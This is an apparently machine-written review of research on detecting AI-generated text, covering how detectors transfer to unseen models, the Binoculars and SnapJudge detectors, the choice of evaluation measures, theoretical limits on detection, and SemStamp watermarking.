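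Antoun and colleagues also trained a classifier to name the model behind a text. With 44 possible labels, its F1 score was only 17.7%. It mostly confused models from the same family, and within a family it tended to confuse neighbouring sizes. It also mixed up GPT-2 and Cerebras-GPT, which share an architecture and have partly similar training data. If a classifier trained to tell two models apart often confuses them, a detector trained on one should have a good chance of recognising text from the other.

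*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* tested more recent models, and its results show that a model's family can be a poor guide to how well detectors transfer. Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on text from Llama 3.3 70B, while transfer among the other models, including the three Qwen sizes, was more stable. Qwen and Solar come from different developers, but their texts had similar linguistic profiles. The DeepSeek model in the experiment was a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's output, so it could belong to either family.

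### Why transfer varies

Experiments directly support some of the possible causes. Solaiman and colleagues varied the sampling method with the model fixed, and varied the size with the family and sampling method fixed. Both changes affected transfer. Antoun and colleagues compared base and chat models, which gives similar but less tightly controlled evidence that instruction tuning affects it too. These experiments don't identify which features of a text make a detector succeed or fail.

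*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* uses correlations to look for such features. The strongest overall correlation was 0.42, for past-tense verbs, so differences in past-tense use account for about 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.42 squared). The strongest feature also depends on the encoder. For RoBERTa detectors it was the pronoun "it", which had a correlation of only 0.24 for DeBERTa detectors. Within single types of text, the best feature had a correlation between 0.36 and 0.68, but the best of 80 features will often look strong partly by chance. Many of the overall correlations for transfer between models remained significant after a strict correction for the number of features tested, 15 for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa.

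Another limitation is that the calculation uses the signed difference between training and test text, so a shift from model A to model B has the opposite sign to a shift from B to A. If a difference in past-tense use harms transfer equally in both directions, the two cases cancel out and the correlation is zero even though the feature matters. The method is therefore better suited to finding reasons for one-way transfer than to measuring how similar two models are.

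Sarvazyan offers a more specific clue about one-way transfer, based on the Flesch score, in which higher values mean easier reading. In the training text for the 175B detectors, the machine texts averaged 72.1 and the human texts 77.1, so a detector could learn to associate harder reading with machines. When a multilingual detector trained on this text was tested on the 7B group, the machine texts it caught averaged 75.1, and the ones it misclassified as human averaged 83.3. This is consistent with the detector having learned that association, but easier texts may differ from harder ones in many other ways, and Sarvazyan did not test whether changing a text's readability changed its classification.

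The conjecture by Pu and colleagues that smaller models make a wider range of similar errors remains untested. It could hold for models of neighbouring sizes and still be consistent with OpenAI's results. The training texts for a detector of GPT-2 124M may contain both crude and subtle errors, but if the crude errors are enough to classify nearly all of those texts, the detector is unlikely to learn the subtle ones. It would then fail on a much larger model that makes only subtle errors, even though its training data included such errors.

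## Can detectors keep pace with new models?

Pu and colleagues conclude that anyone short of money or computing power can train a detector on text from mid-sized models, because it is a good substitute for text from the larger versions. But they describe detecting text from an unseen or non-public generator as "a difficult and open question".

Tianxing He and colleagues were most alarmed by the 42.7% accuracy on GPT-4's news texts of the detector trained without GPT-3 and GPT-4 text. They think this implies that existing detectors would have failed if OpenAI had not given the public access to the two models' output. The other 11 generators represent the models that a detector's builder could have sampled in that case.

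Once a model is public, a detector's developers can collect text from it and retrain the detector. The practical questions are how much of the new model's text the detector misses before retraining, and whether training on more models helps it detect the next one.

### Successive releases from two developers

In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, David (2026) measured how well detectors transfer between successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models wrote whole texts from a title, a story prompt or a summary, whereas those in the 2023 study continued a human opening. David trained a RoBERTa detector on each model's text, set its cut-off to allow about 1% false positives, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table gives the true positive rates for the OpenAI models, in percent.

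| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 92 | 57 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 98 | 81 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 80 | 96 | 75 |
| o4-mini | 56 | 76 | 96 | 98 |

The GPT-3.5 detector still caught 92% of GPT-4o's texts, but only 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. Detectors trained on those three models' text caught 96% to 98%. The newer models' text was therefore still easy to tell from human writing, but the GPT-3.5 detector had not been trained to recognize it.

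David concludes that detectors work less well on new models as the gap between generations grows. Age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both came out in April 2025 and the GPT-3.5 detector did much worse on o4-mini than on GPT-4.1. Unlike the other three models, o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and this may have affected its style.

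The detector trained on the oldest Claude model, Claude 3 Opus, caught 58% of the texts by the newest, Claude 4 Sonnet, while the detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of those by Claude 3 Opus. With OpenAI's models, the detector trained on the oldest caught only 22% of the newest model's texts, and the one trained on the newest caught 56% of the oldest's. Detectors are therefore not consistently better at catching newer models or older ones. Detectors trained on one of the three Sonnet models (3.5, 3.7 and 4) did much better on the other two, catching 79% to 92% of their texts. Since Opus and Sonnet are separate product lines, the weak transfer to and from Claude 3 Opus may not be due to its age alone.

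The cut-offs in these tests are less precise than they look. For GPT-4.1, David had only 667 labelled examples of each kind of text. Half of them were human, which makes about 1,000 human texts in total before the split into training and test sets, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to at most ten human texts. This imprecision matters little for a difference as large as 92% versus 22%, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

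### Binoculars on newer models

Training-free detectors might seem better placed to handle new generators, since they have no training examples to overfit. David tested Binoculars, which scores a passage with two closely related language models, by default Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The score is a ratio:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity is the average negative log probability of the passage's tokens under the first model, so it is higher when that model predicts the passage less well. The log-cross-perplexity measures how unlikely the first model's predictions are, on average, under the second model at the same points in the text. Binoculars divides the first number by the second to get a score, which partly corrects for unusual subjects because they tend to raise both numbers. If the first number is 2.4 and the second is 3.0, the score is 0.8.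 A less predictable passage with values of 3.3 and 3.0 would score 1.1. Binoculars labels a passage as machine-written if its score is below a threshold.

The table shows its true positive rate at 1% false positives, in percent, followed by its AUROC.

| Generator | Academic | News | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62 (0.99) | 41 (0.99) | 99 (0.99) |
| GPT-4o | 0 (0.88) | 1 (0.97) | 40 (0.98) |
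| GPT-4.1 | 0 (0.93) | 9 (0.85) | 27 (0.91) |
| o4-mini | 0 (0.80) | 11 (0.95) | 30 (0.97) |

On academic texts by Claude models, the true positive rate fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Creative writing was easier to detect, with rates of 94% for the oldest model, 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81% for the newest.

David suggests that newer models' text has become statistically closer to human writing, and that GPT-3.5 may have resembled the Falcon models more than its successors do. The thesis doesn't test either explanation.

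The AUROC values look far better than the true positive rates. On GPT-4o's news texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97 but caught only 1% of the texts at the chosen cut-off. This can happen when a few human texts look extremely machine-like. If 3% of human texts looked more machine-like than every machine text, and the other 97% looked less machine-like than any of them, the AUROC would be 0.97. But a cut-off that flagged only 1% of human texts would fall within that 3%, so it would catch no machine texts.

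### Pooled detectors and very low false positive rates

Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a university that checks thousands of essays, so David also tried for 0.1%, using the larger encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and an extra stage of training on texts near the cut-off. Large collections of human text, kept separate from the training data, allowed a more precise cut-off.

One detector was trained on the pooled text of all eight models. In three training runs that differed only in their random seed, its true positive rate was 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0% on GPT-4o, and it ranged from 4.7% to 88.0% on GPT-3.5. New models can't explain this instability, because the training data included text from every generator in the test. David attributes the instability to the small amount of training data, the short texts and the sensitivity of the extra training stage.

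The results were steadier at a slightly higher false positive rate. To catch 90% of each model's texts, the same pooled detectors had to flag between 0.52% and 0.61% of human texts on average.

### More hopeful tests on unseen models

David's transfer tests used detectors trained on text from a single model, whereas Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained theirs on text from many. They took scientific papers from before the release of ChatGPT, removed a passage of mathematical proof or ordinary prose from each, and had one of 15 language models write a replacement in the style of the paper. One of their detectors reads text extracted from the PDF, while another, SnapJudge, reads an image of the page.

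To test detection on new generators, He and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained on text from the other 14, and tested on text from the one left out. The table shows true positive rates in percent at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with a cut-off based on about 350,000 human passages.

| Generator | Text detector on prose, trained on all 15 | Text detector on prose, generator left out | SnapJudge on proofs, trained on all 15 | SnapJudge on proofs, generator left out |
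|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| o4-mini | 89.8 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.6 | 67.6 | 92.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 66.8 |

Leaving out GPT-5.1 made almost no difference, and the largest loss, on Gemini's proofs, was 11.6 points. Most of the losses in David's tests were much larger. The warning by Pu and colleagues therefore seems too pessimistic for a detector trained on a broad range of recent models and used on the same kind of writing.

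When GPT-5.1 was left out of the training data, the data still included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The data had no second Claude or Gemini model, and detection performance generally fell more when either of those two was left out. This fits the 2023 finding that a detector trained on GPT-3 worked on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues' detectors were also built on a 9-billion-parameter language model, far larger than David's RoBERTa, so the number of training models may not be the only reason they did better.

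### New generators or new kinds of text

The detectors in *Detecting the Machine* worked better on text from new generators than on answers to a new set of questions. The DeBERTa detector failed on the new questions because it classified human answers as machine-written. In one test on those questions, it flagged all 200 machine texts but also gave human answers an average machine probability of 85%.

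Subject matter may not be the cause, although the benchmark classifies this as a change of domain. The new questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the same forum supplied 69% of the unique questions in the original collection. Differences in how the two collections were gathered and cleaned could also have caused the detector's errors.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, found that performance dropped by similar amounts on unfamiliar model families and unfamiliar types of text. They trained simple classifiers on 284 linguistic features, such as vocabulary richness and parts of speech, with text from 30 language models. Average macro F1 was 0.741 when a classifier was trained and tested on the same model family, and 0.624 when that family was missing from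 the training data. It fell from 0.903 to 0.800 when the type of text being tested was missing instead.

The effect of leaving a model family out of training varied widely. The score for EleutherAI's models fell from 0.881 to 0.527, while the score for OpenAI's rose from 0.555 to 0.610. Training on text from other families therefore worked slightly better for OpenAI's models than training on their own text, although neither score was good.

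Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, also used linguistic features and found that their classifiers performed much worse on both new domains and new generators. The features that most influenced the classifiers differed between the two training collections. This suggests that such classifiers partly learn differences between machine and human text that are specific to one collection, rather than features that machine-generated text shares in general.

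### Why GPT-5 escaped one detector

Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, built a detector that uses the similarity between sentences. In their training data, the similarity between neighbouring sentences varied more in machine texts than in human ones. They attribute this to repeated statements of the topic and formulaic transitions, which training with human feedback may encourage.

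The detector was 97.1% accurate on the generators it was trained on. Without retraining, it was 92.3% accurate on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 89.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.9% on GPT-5. It wrongly flagged only 0.66% of the human texts in these tests, but missed 61.6% of the GPT-5 texts. The similarity between GPT-5's sentences varied less than in human writing, which is the opposite of the pattern the detector had learned. Adding GPT-5 text to the training data helped but did not fully solve the problem.

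A new model can thus reverse a signal that worked on older ones. Something similar may have happened in 2023, when a detector flagged human news texts more often than those written by GPT-4, though Pu and colleagues did not identify which features were responsible.

The detector's low false positive rate also depends on the length and type of text. In the tests for two of the three new generators, the rate rose to between 64% and 71% on documents under 500 characters, and it was 25% on human-written news. The texts in the 2023 study were about 500 characters long, so this detector might have done badly on them even with a generator it was trained on.

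### A test of a commercial detector

Huang and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a recent version of the commercial detector that had missed most of GPT 5.4's rewritten abstracts. Its developer reports a detection rate above 99% at a false positive rate of 0.004%, in an evaluation that excluded mathematical prompts. On extracted text from GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pangram 4 identified 69.4% of the prose and 32.4% of the proofs, based on its own labels.

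Part of the shortfall came from a cautious cut-off. When Huang and colleagues loosened it to allow 0.1% false positives, the detection rates rose to 87.1% and 65.6%. They set this cut-off using only 3,000 human passages, so it depends on about three of them. Mathematical content clearly made detection harder, and the test doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from the newer models.

Pangram supplied free credits for the experiment but had no part in writing the paper. SnapJudge caught 92.8% of the prose and 91.8% of the proofs, but it had an advantage over Pangram because Huang and colleagues trained it on the same kind of passages. Pangram seems to be improving. Given the original LaTeX code of the prose passages, version 3.3.2 identified 58.1% of them and version 4 identified 79.7%.

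### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Many of the encouraging results for unseen models are AUROC values, but a difference of less than 0.08 in AUROC can mean a large difference in how many human texts a detector wrongly flags. In *Detecting the Machine*, a BERT detector trained on ChatGPT had an AUROC of 0.917 on answers from the unseen Qwen2.5 1.5B. To catch 95% of those answers, it would have had to flag 33.5% of the human ones as well, too many for any school to use it. The same benchmark's RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.993 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and could catch 95% of them while flagging only 3% of human answers.

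Which detector scores higher can also depend on the measure. El Attar and colleagues tested their detectors on new types of text written by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. A detector based on the encoder Longformer had a slightly higher AUROC than their feature-based classifier (0.892 against 0.883) but a much lower macro F1 (0.703 against 0.811). Longformer ranked the texts well, but its cut-off between human and machine text was wrong for the new material.

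Detectors with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Park and Kim compared their detector with an older one, CoCo, and both were 68.85% accurate on GPT-5. CoCo missed 44.4% of GPT-5's texts, while Park and Kim's detector missed 61.6%, but CoCo wrongly flagged 18.1% of human texts, compared with 0.66% for theirs. Park and Kim's detector would be far safer for accusations of cheating. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, compared 15 detection models on seven test sets and found that their ranking varied greatly with both the dataset and the measure.

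### Is there a limit in principle?

If language models imitate human writing ever more closely, detection might eventually become impossible. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues made this argument precise in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They proved that no detector can exceed

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. This is the largest possible difference between the probability that a machine text belongs to some set of texts and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

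The bound follows from the definition of TV. The texts that a detector flags form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. The expression above is the area under the highest curve that meets both conditions. If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of machine texts. If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.595, which is little better than guessing.

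The theorem does not establish how large TV is for any real model or whether it is shrinking, but detection results give a lower bound. SnapJudge caught 92.8% of the recent models' prose passages with about 0.1% false positives, so TV for those passages must be close to 0.93 or higher. The theorem's limit on detection is therefore not yet the main obstacle for this kind of writing.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that even a small difference between human and machine writing becomes detectable with enough text. Suppose some feature occurs in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones. Judging a single text by that feature gives an AUROC of 0.55. Counting how often the feature occurs in 100 independent texts from the same source raises the AUROC to about 0.92, and using 400 texts raises it above 0.99.

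This helps a website check whether an account posts machine-written reviews, but a teacher often has only one essay. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences are not independent, so detection may improve more slowly than in the example.

Both results concern the best possible detector, which would have exact information about how human and machine text differ. A detector used on a new generator lacks that information, so it can fail even when TV is close to 1. David's GPT-3.5 detector failed this way on o4-mini, while a retrained one caught 98%.

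### Watermarks

Tianxing He has also worked on watermarking, which avoids the need to recognise a new model's style. The generator leaves a hidden statistical mark in its text, and anyone with the key can test for it. Earlier watermarks often marked the choice of individual words, so rewording the text can remove them. *SemStamp* (2024), by Abe Bohan Hou, Jingyu Zhang, He and colleagues, puts the mark in the meaning of whole sentences.

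SemStamp works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Random planes divide the space into regions.
2. The region of the previous sentence, together with a secret key, determines which regions are allowed for the next one.
3. The generator proposes sentences until one falls in an allowed region.
4. The detector counts how many sentences in a text fall in allowed regions, and checks whether there are more than chance would produce.

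If a quarter of the regions are allowed, about 5 of 20 human sentences should fall in them by chance. A count of 15 would be more than five standard deviations higher, which is strong evidence of a watermark. A reworded sentence usually keeps roughly the same meaning, so it often stays in the same region.

People may alter text to avoid detection. *Stumbling Blocks*, a 2024 study that He co-authored, found that existing detectors became much less reliable against deliberate attempts to evade them. Pudasaini and colleagues also list paraphrasing as a weakness of watermarks.

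A watermark can work from the day a model is released, without any training examples. But as *Detecting the Machine* points out, it requires the cooperation of the model's provider. If the provider publishes the model's weights, users can also run it without the watermarking step. Watermarking therefore doesn't help detect text from a non-public generator whose developer doesn't want that text to be recognised.
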